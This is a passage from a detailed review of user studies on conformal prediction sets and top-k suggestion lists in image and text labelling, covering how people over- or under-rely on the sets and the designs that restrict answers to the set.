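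The results with the weaker model don't support the claim either. Cresswell and colleagues report that adoption stayed close to coverage for both kinds of set, whichever model they used.

### Matching the coverage is not the same as relying well

The claim also assumes that people should answer from a set as often as it contains the right answer. That rate is correct for someone who always knows the answer, because they would answer from outside the set exactly when the right answer is missing. Someone who knows nothing about the case should always answer from the set.

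Suppose a person can't read the Reddit comments at all and has only the top-3 lists. Each candidate on the list has a 31.5% chance of being right, and each of the seven other labels has a 0.8% chance. If this person always guesses from the list, they will be right 31.5% of the time. If they instead choose a label outside the list in a random 8% of cases, to match the stated coverage of 92%, their adoption rate will look perfectly calibrated, but their accuracy will fall to 29.0%.

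Psychologists call this mistake probability matching. When one outcome occurs 70% of the time and another 30%, many people predict the first about 70% of the time, although they would be right more often if they always predicted it. Participants who read "92% probability" on every screen may have done something similar. An adoption rate of 92% for conformal sets could therefore reflect either this habit or good judgement.

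Most participants had some knowledge but not perfect knowledge, so their best adoption rate was probably between the coverage and 100%. A rate of 97% for lists with 95% coverage could therefore be exactly right.

The adoption and coverage rates put some limits on how often people relied on a set that lacked the right answer. On objects, 5.0% of the top-3 lists lacked it. Adoption was 2.0 points above coverage, so people must have stayed with such a list in at least 2.0% of all cases, or 40% of the cases where the list lacked the answer. The corresponding minimum for conformal sets is about 15%. In both groups the true figure could be as high as 100%. On emotions, the figure for top-3 lists could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

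To settle this, researchers would have to report two parts of the reliance table separately: how often people chose an answer from the set when the right answer was missing, and how often they chose one outside the set when it contained the right answer. They would need both figures for each set size, because if people rejected large sets more often whether or not the right answer was in them, that would only show that people find large sets less convincing.

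### Shorter sets or a useful signal?

The accuracy results need an explanation whether or not people over-trusted the top-3 lists. Cresswell and colleagues attribute them to both possible reasons from the previous section: conformal sets had fewer wrong candidates on average, and their size indicated the model's confidence.

The participants' mistakes on emotions suggest that the number of wrong candidates mattered a great deal. People with top-3 lists answered from the list for 94% of comments but were right for only 55.4%. Lists without the right answer explain at most 5.6 percentage points of this gap, so people picked a wrong candidate from a list that also contained the right one for at least a third of all comments. The same calculation gives at least a quarter for conformal sets. People answered from outside the list or set for only 6% to 8% of comments, so better decisions about when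 to do so could have improved accuracy much less.

The breakdown by set size also supports this. Conformal sets helped most when they were singletons, which contain no wrong candidates if the right answer is there. But a singleton is also the strongest signal of confidence a set can give. The trial can't show whether someone who hesitated between two emotions and then saw only one suggestion chose it because the other was absent or because they inferred that the model was sure.

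Response times also don't show whether people treated a large conformal set as a warning. People who saw these sets took longer over cases where the set was large, but the same cases also took longer for people with top-3 lists and people without help, who never saw the conformal sets. Both of those groups were also less accurate on these cases, so the cases that were hard for the model were evidently hard for people too.

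One control would be to keep the sizes of the conformal sets but shuffle them among the cases, so that size no longer carried information. But this would also reduce coverage, because conformal sets can be short without losing coverage only where the model is likely to be right. A singleton assigned to a random comment would contain the right emotion only 67.2% of the time.

A better trial would change the display instead, by adding two groups to the original design:

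- One group would see the usual top-3 list with a note saying how many candidates the conformal set for that case contains. These people would have the signal without the shorter set.
- The other would see the conformal set padded to a constant length with labels that the model considers very unlikely, in random order. These people would have few plausible wrong candidates but no visible change in size.

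If the first group did about as well as people with ordinary conformal sets, the signal would explain most of the advantage. If the second group did, the smaller number of tempting wrong answers would explain it. The padding doesn't hide the signal completely, because someone who sees "banana, envelope, trash bin" beside a yellow fruit may guess that the model was sure. Participants should also give a first answer before they see any suggestions. The trial should include both ranked and unranked top-3 lists, because an unranked list, unlike a singleton, doesn't reveal the model's top answer.

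### An earlier study of sets that lacked the right answer

A smaller study, *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), includes one of the figures missing from the trial. Its two experiments used images from CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs with a hundred possible labels.

In the first experiment, 15 people saw the model's top answer for each of 18 images and another 15 saw a conformal set. Both groups were right 76% of the time, but people with sets reported more trust in the model (8.0 against 5.9 on a ten-point scale) and found its predictions more useful (6.9 against 5.4). This comparison showed no improvement in accuracy, although the abstract suggests that sets improve the performance of human-AI teams compared with the top answer, and *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites the study as evidence that sets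 can raise human accuracy.

The experiment doesn't show that sets are useless either, because its groups of 15 were probably too small to detect a difference in accuracy, as Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. If the true effect had been d = 0.5, similar to those in the later trial, an experiment of this size would have detected it only about one time in four.

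Cresswell and colleagues criticise the choice of images. Babbar and colleagues picked them by hand, so the stated coverage of 90% no longer applied. For six of the images, the top answer was wrong but the set contained the right one. This selection should have favoured the sets, which makes the equal accuracy in this experiment more surprising.

The second experiment tested a way to make sets smaller. The model left some images to the person without any suggestion, and Babbar and colleagues recalibrated the sets on the remaining images. One group of 30 people used this system, while another 30 saw an ordinary conformal set for every image. For three of the 15 images, the ordinary set contained only wrong labels. For one of these, an image of a forest, the set was willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile and lizard. The screen still described the classifier as 90% sure that the set contained the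 answer.

For those three images, 93% of the answers (about 84 of 90) came from the set, so at most 7% were right. The other group saw a message that the model was unsure and had no suggestion, and the reported averages imply that about 28% of their answers were right. The wrong suggestions apparently drew people away from answers they could have found on their own.

This is direct evidence of over-reliance on variable-size sets. It comes from only three images, which Babbar and colleagues chose because the model did badly on them, so 93% isn't a reliable estimate for other sets. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that varying the size of sets is enough to make people trust them as much as they should. The set for the forest had five candidates, which should have been a warning.

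For the other 12 images, both groups saw a set containing the right answer, but the recalibrated sets were smaller. People chose a wrong candidate from the set 6% of the time with the smaller sets and 19% with the larger ones. Accuracy was 88% with the smaller sets and 81% with the larger ones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). Zhang and colleagues object that the two groups' sets came from different methods, so size may not be the only relevant difference. As in the later trial, a smaller set also indicated greater confidence.

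### A later trial without fixed lists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is the closest follow-up to the three-task trial, by the same research group and with nearly the same design. Its 600 new participants had to recognise occupations in photographs, occupations in short biographies or emotions in recorded speech. Compared with no help, ordinary conformal sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 46% to 63% on the biographies and by 34% to 36% on the recordings, depending on the gender of the person described or speaking. The gains on the photographs were smaller and less certain.

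One group used average-k sets, which vary in size but lack the conformal guarantee. The researchers tuned these sets to about the same coverage as the conformal sets, and the two kinds helped people roughly equally. This suggests that people benefit from the variation in size and the level of coverage, whichever method produces them.

The follow-up strengthens the evidence that variable-size sets are better than no help. But it had no group with top-3 lists, so it can't show whether variable sets are better than fixed ones or whether people trust fixed lists too much. It also gives another reason not to judge sets by how often people answer from them. When sets helped with some kinds of cases more than others, the differences in accuracy were related to the size of the sets and the number of singletons, but not strongly to how often people answered from the sets.

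## Labelling images when there are a thousand possible labels

In the trial with lists of three, people chose among at most 20 labels, and the variable sets averaged fewer than three candidates. With far more labels, a variable set can grow much longer than a fixed list, and anyone who rejects it has to search through many other labels for a better answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ImageNet's thousand labels. They also corrupted most of the photographs, so that people used the model on out-of-distribution images as well as ordinary ones.

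### Four displays and eight groups of photographs

They preregistered the experiment, recruited 600 people through Prolific and analysed the answers of 599. Each person labelled 16 photographs with one of four displays:

- no suggestions
- the model's top answer, with its model score
- a top-10 list, with a score for each candidate
- a variable-size set built with RAPS for 95% coverage, in order of model score but without the scores

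The variable sets were the only suggestions without scores, so if they did better or worse than the top-10 lists, the experiment can't show whether the reason was their varying length or the missing scores.

Participants could always look beyond the suggestions. They could type a word to search the labels, or open a tree of categories and look at an example picture for each label. They earned 25 cents for each correct answer and could see their running total.

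Each person saw 4 ordinary photographs and 12 with simulated blur, snow or frost. Zhang and colleagues had tried 15 kinds of corruption and kept the five that most reduced the accuracy of the top answer. They sorted both the ordinary and the corrupted photographs by difficulty and by the size of the variable set, which gave eight groups of ten. A photograph counted as easy if the model gave the right label a score of at least about 0.49, and hard otherwise. Sets counted as smaller or larger relative to others of the same difficulty, so a "smaller" set for a hard corrupted photograph still had about 30 candidates.

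The table shows for how many of the ten photographs in each group a display contained the right label.

| Group | Top answer | Top-10 list | Variable set | Average size of variable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, easy, smaller sets | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.6 |
| Ordinary, easy, larger sets | 10 | 10 | 10 | 19.5 |
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 4 | 10 | 9 | 8.0 |
| Ordinary, hard, larger sets | 5 | 9 | 9 | 51.5 |
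| Corrupted, easy, smaller sets | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Corrupted, easy, larger sets | 10 | 10 | 10 | 28.1 |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 0 | 6 | 9 | 30.1 |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 1 | 2 | 9 | 90.8 |

### Easy photographs

On easy ordinary photographs, people shown variable-size sets were no more accurate than people shown the top answer or the top-10 list, and were sometimes less accurate. This follows largely from the definition of "easy". The top answer was right for all 40 easy photographs, so extra candidates could only distract people.

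The effect was clearer on easy corrupted photographs. People were right 89.6% of the time with the top answer (95% interval 85.5% to 93.4%), 85.7% with the top-10 list (81.0% to 89.6%) and 79.5% with the variable set (75.1% to 83.6%). The right label was on the screen every time, so everyone who made a mistake with only the top answer had rejected a correct suggestion, which is under-reliance.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the scores may have helped people with top-10 lists, since the variable sets were shorter, averaging five candidates. But that average covers only the smaller sets, while the accuracy figure covers both smaller and larger sets. Together, the sets averaged about 17 candidates, so their length could explain the lower accuracy just as well as the missing scores.

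### Hard ordinary photographs

Variable-size sets looked most useful on hard ordinary photographs for which the sets were smaller. People were right 74.2% of the time with variable-size sets (66.5% to 81.3%), 64.5% with the top-10 list (56.4% to 71.7%) and 55.6% with the top answer (47.2% to 63.7%). The intervals for variable-size sets and the top-10 list overlap, so the ten-point gap may be partly chance. Each participant saw only one photograph from this group, so there were only about 150 answers per display.

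When the sets were larger, accuracy with them fell to 52.8% (43.5% to 60.9%). The correct average sizes here are 8.0 for the smaller sets and 51.5 for the larger ones, as the article's table of test images shows. The article's results text mistakenly gives 2.6 and 19.5, which are the averages for the easy photographs. Jessica Hullman, one of the experimenters, later gave an average of about 30 candidates for hard ordinary photographs, which fits only the correct figures. The mistake could mislead anyone choosing a maximum set size, because the drop in accuracy occurred with sets of about 50 candidates, not about 20.

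The drop may come from harder photographs rather than longer sets. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the effort of reading more candidates, but people who saw no suggestions also did worse on the photographs with larger sets. Their answers were an average of 3.8 steps from the right label in the tree of categories, compared with 2.4 for photographs with smaller sets.

Zhang and colleagues compared the displays on the same photographs. They concluded that people labelled ordinary photographs slightly less accurately with larger prediction sets than with the top answer or the top-10 list. On hard photographs, there was no noticeable difference between the three displays in how far people's labels were from the right one.

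People often answered wrongly even when the right label was on the screen. Zhang and colleagues report that this was true of 60% of wrong answers with variable sets and 80% with top-10 lists. Their other figures imply higher shares for ordinary photographs. With variable sets, 27% of answers for these photographs were wrong, but only 5% of the photographs had a set without the right label, so the right label was on the screen for at least four in five of the mistakes. The same calculation for top-10 lists gives about nine in ten. The reported percentages may be lower because they count only mistakes in which people picked a wrong candidate from the display.

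### A top-10 list that made people less accurate

The largest differences appeared on hard corrupted photographs. The table gives accuracy with 95% intervals.

| | No help | Top answer | Top-10 list | Variable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets (average 30) | 23.6% (19.3–27.6) | 16.9% (13.5–20.7) | 36.3% (31.4–41.3) | 45.1% (41.0–51.6) |
| Larger sets (average 91) | 52.2% (47.0–57.7) | 40.9% (36.1–46.0) | 30.1% (25.3–34.4) | 51.1% (45.9–56.5) |

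For the photographs with larger sets, the top-10 list lowered accuracy from 52.2% to 30.1%. It contained the right label for only two of the ten photographs. If it did no harm on those two, accuracy on the other eight must have fallen by about 28 percentage points or more. People without suggestions found many of these labels with the search tool. The list evidently led many people to a wrong answer even though they had the same tool.

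For the photographs with smaller sets, the top-10 list contained the right label six times out of ten and raised accuracy from 23.6% to 36.3%. The scores beside the candidates didn't prevent the harm from the worse lists, though they might have helped people recognize those lists.

For the photographs with larger sets, people who saw only the model's top answer chose the right label more often than people who saw the top-10 list, even though the top answer was wrong nine times out of ten. They were right 40.9% of the time, about 11 percentage points more. They also searched more, with 60% mentioning in their written accounts that they used the category tree to find a better label, compared with fewer than 30% of people with either longer display. One obviously wrong label may be easier to dismiss than ten candidates, which can give the impression that the search is already done.

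### Why variable sets held up, and why they didn't always help

Variable-size sets avoided this harm because they expanded to include more candidates. On hard corrupted photographs, they averaged 30 and 91 candidates in the two groups, and in each group they contained the right label for nine out of ten photographs.

With smaller sets, accuracy nearly doubled, from 23.6% without help to 45.1%. With larger sets, accuracy was about the same as without help. The sets contained the right label 90% of the time, but people were right only 51.1% of the time, so in at least 38.9% of cases they failed to choose the right label when the set included it.

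A probable reason is that people who recognised the object could type its name into the search box, while those who didn't still had 91 candidates to examine. People working unaided recognised more than half of the objects in this group but fewer than a quarter in the group with smaller sets, so suggestions could help more there. Because the two groups contained different photographs, the results don't show that 30 candidates help and 91 don't.

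People's answers to hard corrupted photographs were closer to the right label when the sets were larger (3.4 steps away, against 4.2). Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer sets may still give useful clues, but the photographs themselves are the more likely cause, because the difference was bigger among people who saw no sets. Their answers averaged 5.7 steps away for the photographs with smaller sets and at most 3.7 for those with larger sets.

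*Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) describes a way to shorten very long sets by replacing groups of similar labels with a broader category. Its developers compared the results with ordinary conformal sets on 500 samples from each of two datasets, and preferred the broader categories significantly more often. They found very abstract labels such as "object" generally unhelpful. Since they were judging their own method, the comparison is only weak evidence that other people would benefit.

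#### How typical the photographs were

The hard corrupted photographs in the experiment were unusually favourable to variable sets. Before choosing them, Zhang and colleagues had tested the sets on 25,000 photographs with each kind of corruption. Coverage averaged about 80%, well below the 95% target, and ranged from 72% to 91%.

Coverage must have been lower still on the hard photographs alone. Based on counts in the article's appendix, about 29% of the corrupted photographs were easy. If both displays contained the right label for all of these, variable sets contained it for about 71% of the hard ones and top-10 lists for about 58%. The corresponding figures for the photographs selected for the experiment were 90% and 40%, so the selection made variable sets look better than usual and top-10 lists look worse.

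The selection doesn't seem to have been deliberate. Hullman writes that they would have had to cherry-pick photographs to make the sets fail as badly as the top answer did. She adds that they would ideally have tested cases where the stated coverage was false.

Each group also had only ten photographs. The statistical model allows for differences between people but not between photographs within a group, so the intervals don't show how much the results would change with other photographs. In an abstract on their project page, Zhang and colleagues write that the sets "excel" at helping people with corrupted photographs. In the article's later abstract, they claim only "some advantage", which fits the evidence better.

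#### When sets don't grow enough

Variable sets keep their coverage on unfamiliar images only if the method lets them become long. Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, found much worse results with other RAPS settings and a 90% target. They calibrated the sets on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then tested them on corrupted ones at five levels of severity. These are their averages for one network, ResNet-152:

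| Corruption | RAPS coverage | RAPS set size | APS coverage | APS set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 54% | 4.3 | 84% | 138 |
| Motion blur | 62% | 3.7 | 87% | 81 |

APS, which has no penalty for long sets, came much closer to the target, but only by producing sets so long that few people would read them to the end. At the highest severity, RAPS coverage fell to 12% for reduced contrast and 39% for motion blur. A person would have seen a few candidates, with little sign that usually none of them was correct.

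The studies differ in more than the RAPS settings. With reduced contrast, the top answer was right for 76% of photographs in Zhang and colleagues' tests, compared with an average of 39% for ResNet-152. The corruption was therefore either milder or less harmful to their network. Still, variable sets don't necessarily have the good coverage found in their experiment.

*Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) reports the same weakness across several networks and 19 kinds of corruption. Ordinary conformal sets were about the same size whether their actual coverage was high or low. The paper proposes a method that explicitly enlarges sets when the model is uncertain. The larger sets it produced consistently had lower coverage, so a large set could at least serve as a warning.

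Corrupting the photographs made the task harder for people as well as for the model. Without help, participants correctly labelled 53% of ordinary photographs and 38% of corrupted ones. Other shifts affect mainly the model. Kasa and Taylor also tested ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that people can identify but another network got wrong. RAPS sets for ResNet-152 averaged about three candidates and contained the right label only 17% of the time. People would probably do better without those suggestions, as they did without the worst top-10 lists.

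### Set size and the accuracy of the top answer

On ordinary photographs, set size was a good guide to whether the top answer was right. Zhang and colleagues built sets for 25,000 photographs not used for calibration. Of these sets, 13,967 had at most one candidate, and 96.1% of those contained the right label. The top answer was right for 82.5% of all the photographs, so it was right only about 65% of the time when the set had two or more candidates.

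Set size was a much weaker guide to whether the set contained the right label. Coverage was between 94.6% and 97.8% in every size range that Zhang and colleagues report. A long set was therefore a reason to doubt the top answer, but not to look outside the set.

Singletons were less reliable on corrupted photographs than on ordinary ones, where they were right 96% of the time. Among ordinary photographs, 539 of the singletons were for hard photographs, almost exactly the number of singletons that lacked the right label. If the hard singletons were also the wrong ones among corrupted photographs, about 84% of singletons there were right, ranging from 93% for one kind of blur to 74% for frost. That is still much higher than the accuracy of top answers across all corrupted photographs, which was only 43%. But someone who had learned how far to trust singletons from ordinary photographs would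 have trusted these too much.

Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, compared two measures of uncertainty, the size of the prediction set and the model's score for its top answer. They discarded the model's least certain answers step by step, up to 90% of them, and averaged the accuracy of the answers that remained. On ImageNetV2, a newer collection of photographs with the same thousand labels, the average was 86.5% using set size and 86.9% using the top answer's score. The sets were built with the simple conformal score and a 95% target. With a 99% target, the average using set size was 82.9%.

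Size can therefore carry nearly as much information as the score, although it is coarser and depends on the chosen coverage. In some cases it carries no information. Chau and colleagues used a network trained on only ten labels to test whether size could separate familiar images from images of other kinds of object. The result was 82.8% with a 99% coverage target, 53.9% with 95%, and exactly 50% with 90%, which is no better than guessing. At the 90% target, one candidate was enough for every image, so all the sets had the same size.

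Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that the accuracy of singletons comes from the model's confidence, not from conformal prediction. Coverage is only an average over all sets, so a model with two possible diagnoses could in an extreme case return both for 90% of patients and a single wrong one for the other 10%. Coverage would be 90%, but every singleton would be wrong. In their tests on skin photographs, however, singletons contained the right label more often than the target required. They recommend setting a threshold directly on the model's confidence if the aim is to pick out answers people can safely accept.

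### How people used the displays

Over all 16 photographs, people were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top-10 list and 66% with the variable set. People were more accurate with top-10 lists than with variable sets on ordinary photographs (76% to 73%), but less accurate on corrupted ones (59% to 63%). At these rates, variable sets give higher overall accuracy only if more than about 43% of the photographs are corrupted.

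Participants didn't value the variable sets more highly than the other displays. Afterwards, Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay to use the same display for another 16 photographs. The average was $1.84 for the top-10 list, $1.78 for the variable set and $1.70 for the top answer, but these differences could be due to chance. People overvalued all three displays, which had increased average earnings by only $0.86 to $0.98 compared with no help.

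Many participants also described how they had worked. Of those with variable sets, 39% looked at the suggestions first and then judged them, while 23% formed their own idea first and checked it against the set. For top-10 lists the shares were 32% and 20%. A quarter of people with top-10 lists used them only when they couldn't recognise the object, compared with a tenth of people with variable sets. In their discussion of the experiment, Hullman and colleagues point out that a set without the right answer can still help, because a person can start from a wrong candidate and look for similar labels outside the set.

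The records also show what share of people took all their answers from the display. The shares for corrupted and ordinary photographs aren't directly comparable, because each person had 12 chances to give an answer outside the display on corrupted photographs and only 4 on ordinary ones. Assuming every answer had the same chance of coming from the display, the shares can be converted into rough adoption rates.

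| Display and photographs | People who answered only from the display | Estimated adoption rate | Realised coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer, ordinary | 39% | 79% | 73% |
| Top answer, corrupted | 3% | 75% | 53% |
| Top-10 list, ordinary | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| Top-10 list, corrupted | 25% | 89% | 70% |
| Variable set, ordinary | 90% | 97% | 95% |
| Variable set, corrupted | 48% | 94% | 95% |

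These estimates could be several percentage points out because people and photographs differ. Even so, the gap for top-10 lists on corrupted photographs is large enough to show substantial over-reliance. People appear to have answered from the list about 89% of the time, although it contained the right label only 70% of the time. With variable-size sets, the two rates nearly matched.

The trial with lists of three suggested this pattern but didn't clearly show it. However, people chose a listed answer about nine times out of ten with either display, and the main difference was that the variable sets contained the right label more often. The results don't show that people used the size of a set to decide when to trust it. As in that trial, people would probably have given some of the listed answers without seeing the set. If coverage on the hard corrupted photographs had been nearer the estimated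 71%, the same behaviour would have meant over-reliance on variable sets too.

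## Requiring people to answer from the set

In the experiments described so far, people could always answer from outside the set, but they often chose from sets that lacked the right answer or rejected correct suggestions. Eleni Straitouri, Manuel Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems propose systems that show people a set of candidates and accept only an answer from it.

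### The case for removing the choice

A person who is allowed to answer from outside the set has to judge both which candidate is best and whether the set contains the right answer. The second judgement is hard because it depends on knowing where the model tends to fail. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2023), by Straitouri, Lequn Wang and colleagues, notes that nobody yet knows how to keep people from misplacing their trust in a classifier. If people have to answer from the set, they no longer need to judge when to trust it, because the designer makes that decision for them by choosing the coverage.

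In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez describe a trade-off in choosing how large the sets should be. A shorter set leaves fewer wrong candidates to choose from but is more likely to exclude the right answer, in which case the person is certain to be wrong. Accuracy equals the coverage (how often the set contains the right answer) multiplied by how often people pick the right answer when it is there.

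The table shows how this might work for 1,000 images with 16 possible labels. The first and last rows use the accuracy of the model and of unaided people in the experiment described below. The two middle rows are invented.

| What the person can choose from | Sets containing the right answer | Right answers given | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top answer only | 848 | 848 | 84.8% |
| Short sets | 960 | 900 | 90.0% |
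| Long sets | 990 | 830 | 83.0% |
| All 16 labels | 1,000 | 760 | 76.0% |

If the set contains only the top answer, the model is working alone, and if it contains every label, the person is. A designer who tries the whole range and keeps the best setting therefore does at least as well as the better of the two, apart from errors in the tuning. This is the strongest argument for the approach, because there is no such guarantee when people can answer outside the set. On the emotion task in the three-task trial, for example, people with conformal sets did worse than the model's top answer. A well-tuned system that required them to answer from the set would at worst have shown them only that answer.

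By the same reasoning, once a model improves enough to be right more often than a person choosing between two or three candidates, the best set always contains just one answer, which leaves the person nothing to decide.

### How monotonicity speeds up the tuning

To find the best setting, the designer has to know how accurate people are at each coverage level. The 2023 system estimated this with a formula for how people choose among candidates, but Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez wanted to learn it from real answers. The number of different thresholds is at most the number of calibration cases, which was 120 in their experiment. Testing each one separately would take many answers, and people would give many of those answers using badly chosen sets.

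They treat the search as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler trying to find the best of many slot machines while losing as little as possible on the others. Their method relies on conformal sets for the same image being nested. Lowering the threshold only removes candidates from the bottom of the model's ranking, and raising it only adds them.

They also assume that removing wrong candidates never hurts. A person who finds the right answer in a larger set would also have found it in any smaller set that still contained it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call this counterfactual monotonicity.

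Suppose a noisy photograph shows a dog, and the model ranks cat first, dog second, bear third and 13 other labels after them. A person sees {cat, dog, bear} and picks "dog". Under the assumption, they would also have been right with {cat, dog}. They would certainly have been wrong with {cat}, which doesn't include "dog". If they had picked "bear" instead, then under the same assumption they would have been wrong with every larger set too, and only the result for {cat, dog} would be unknown.

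The algorithm starts with the threshold in the middle of the range. Each answer gives a result for at least half of the thresholds that don't have one yet, so about seven answers give one result for each of 120 thresholds. After enough rounds, the algorithm drops thresholds that are clearly worse than another. The upper bound on right answers lost during the search grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of thresholds, rather than the square root of the number itself.

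No experiment can test the assumption directly, because a person who has seen an image with one set can't see it for the first time again with another. A weaker version, called interventional monotonicity, requires only that people are on average at least as accurate with the smaller set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that this held in their data for images that weren't too easy, among both the more and the less accurate participants. To check what happens when the assumption fails, they shuffled each image's right and wrong results among the sets that contained the right answer, which removed any link between accuracy and set size. One version of the algorithm then chose a threshold that gave 3.8% lower accuracy than the best threshold.

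### The experiment

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 2,751 people through Prolific, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs. Each photograph belonged to one of 16 categories, such as chair, oven, bear or truck, and had enough artificial noise to make it hard to recognise. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the model, VGG-19, a network from 2014.

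Each photograph had 16 possible sets, from the top answer alone to the full list of labels. The questionnaires covered all 19,200 combinations of photograph and set, with an average of about ten answers for each, so the researchers could work out how accurate people would be at any coverage level without running a new experiment for each.

The researchers tested two versions of the system. In the strict version, people could choose only from the set. The lenient version encouraged people to answer from the set but let them pick any remaining label through an "Other" option. In both versions, people could choose from all 16 labels if the set was empty.

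People were more accurate with the strict version at every coverage level where the sets were competitive. The two versions became similar only when the target coverage was so low that many sets were empty and everyone was choosing freely. The article plots the best accuracy and the gap between the versions as curves but doesn't give the values.

The result also helps explain whether variable sets help because they are short or because their size signals confidence, which the three-task trial left open. In the strict version, people did not have to decide whether to trust the set, so the signal had little use. They were still more accurate with smaller sets that contained the right answer, so having fewer wrong candidates appears to help by itself. The comparison is imperfect because a small set contains the right answer only if the model ranks that answer highly, and images where it does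 may also be easier for people. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reduced this problem by comparing images of similar difficulty.

#### A possible disadvantage for the lenient version

Reusing answers may have put the lenient version at a disadvantage. The method assumes that the coverage level affects people's answers only through the set they see, which is reasonable if they have to answer from the set. But someone with a free choice should be much less willing to choose an answer outside {cat, dog} if the system misses the right answer once in a hundred cases than if it misses it once in five. The analysis counts the same answers towards every coverage level that would produce that set, so people couldn't adjust to any particular level.

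A lenient system might do better than the one tested here if it displayed the stated coverage and gave feedback after every case, as in the three-task trial. Nobody has yet compared such a system with a strict version.

### Why the freedom to leave cost accuracy

Most sets contain the right answer, so people who are allowed to answer from outside the set have many more chances to reject a good set by mistake than to reject a bad one correctly. Take the short sets from the table above, of which 960 contain the right answer and 40 don't. Suppose people answer from outside 20 of the 40 bad sets and find the right answer in 12 of those cases. Suppose they also reject 40 of the 960 good sets, including 35 from which they would otherwise have picked the right answer. They gain 12 right answers and lose 35, so accuracy falls from 90.0% to 87.7%.

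These people are good at recognizing when a set lacks the correct answer. They answer from outside such sets 12 times as often as they do when the set contains it, yet they still do worse than if they were required to answer from the set. When coverage is high, being allowed to answer from outside the set helps only people who almost never do so when the set contains the correct answer.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez give a similar explanation in an appendix. They counted how often people using the lenient version answered correctly even though the set lacked the right answer, and how often they answered incorrectly even though the set contained it. The second case was consistently more common.

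However, the second number combines two kinds of mistake, leaving a good set and picking a wrong candidate within it. Only the first comes from having the "Other" option, since people also pick wrong candidates in the strict version. In the example, people were wrong with 95 good sets but left only 40 of those. If they had never left a good set, they would still have been wrong with 60, five times the 12 escapes, even though the lenient version would then have been more accurate. This number therefore can't be used to explain why the strict version won.

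The group released its data and code under the name Networks-Learning (2023). The notes to the code describe the second count differently, as the number of times people answered from outside a set that contained the right answer. That count is much closer to the number of correct answers lost by letting people answer from outside the set, though it is still slightly too high, because some of those people would have picked a wrong candidate from the set. The two kinds of mistake can be separated in the released data, but the article doesn't report them separately.

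Even without those numbers, the strict version's higher accuracy is evidence of under-reliance. If people had trusted the sets blindly, nobody would have used the "Other" option and the two versions would have given the same accuracy. Because the strict version did better, people must have used "Other" in some cases where they would have chosen correctly from the set, unless the extra option also changed how carefully they looked at the candidates.

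With these images, people lost more by rejecting good sets than they gained by rejecting bad ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that over-trust is the main problem with candidate sets. Over-reliance may still have been common, because people may have gained little simply by seldom rejecting bad sets, as Babbar and colleagues found with their three images. A strict system prevents under-reliance but guarantees over-reliance whenever the set is bad, because everyone has to answer from it.

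### People who would have been right on their own

The main objection to strict systems is that they make some people fail where they would have succeeded alone. A doctor who correctly recognises a rare disease can't enter it if it isn't in the model's set. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, address this objection to their own approach, citing the medical principle "first, do no harm".

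The system causes counterfactual harm in a case if a person who answered correctly without it would have answered wrongly with it. Average harm is the share of all cases where this happens.

Nobody can observe both answers under the same conditions, but the monotonicity assumption solves this problem. There are three possibilities:

- If the person is wrong alone, the system can't make the answer worse, so there is no harm.
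- If the person is right alone and the set contains the right answer, there is no harm either. Working alone amounts to choosing from the largest possible set, so by monotonicity the person would also be right with the smaller one.
- If the person is right alone and the set excludes the right answer, the person has to be wrong with the system, so there is harm.

Average harm is therefore the share of cases in which a person would answer correctly alone but the set excludes the right answer. A designer can measure this from people's unaided answers before anyone uses the system.

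The short sets in the earlier example exclude the right answer for 40 of the 1,000 images. If people working alone get 24 of those 40 right, harm is 2.4%. Accuracy still rises from 76% to 90%, because the system corrects 164 wrong answers, more than enough to offset the 24 right answers lost. The long sets exclude the right answer for only 10 images. If people alone get 6 of these right, harm falls to 0.6%, but people give 70 fewer right answers than with the short sets.

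#### How much harm there was

Straitouri and colleagues measured this trade-off on the same collection of noisy photographs. They used simulated choices with five networks, and real answers from the earlier experiment with VGG-19. Every system that ever removed a label caused some harm. At the noise level used in the experiment, the most accurate systems caused harm in more than 1% of cases, which would break a limit set at that level. On less noisy photographs, there was hardly any conflict between accuracy and limiting harm.

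The conflict was fairly mild even on the noisier photographs. According to a note in the appendix, the thresholds with the highest accuracy caused harm close to 1%, meaning that about one time in a hundred, the system led someone to a wrong answer when they would have been right alone. For comparison, the model's top answer alone was about 8 percentage points more accurate than unaided people.

A designer can also set a limit on harm in advance, using a method that resembles the calibration of conformal sets. If k of the n calibration cases are harmful at a given threshold, the designer accepts the threshold only if (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than the limit. With 120 cases and a limit of 1%, no case may be harmful, because one would give 2/121, or 1.7%. With a limit of 5%, up to five may be harmful. Small calibration samples therefore rule out many thresholds that would have been acceptable,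 and Straitouri and colleagues found that larger samples ruled out fewer.

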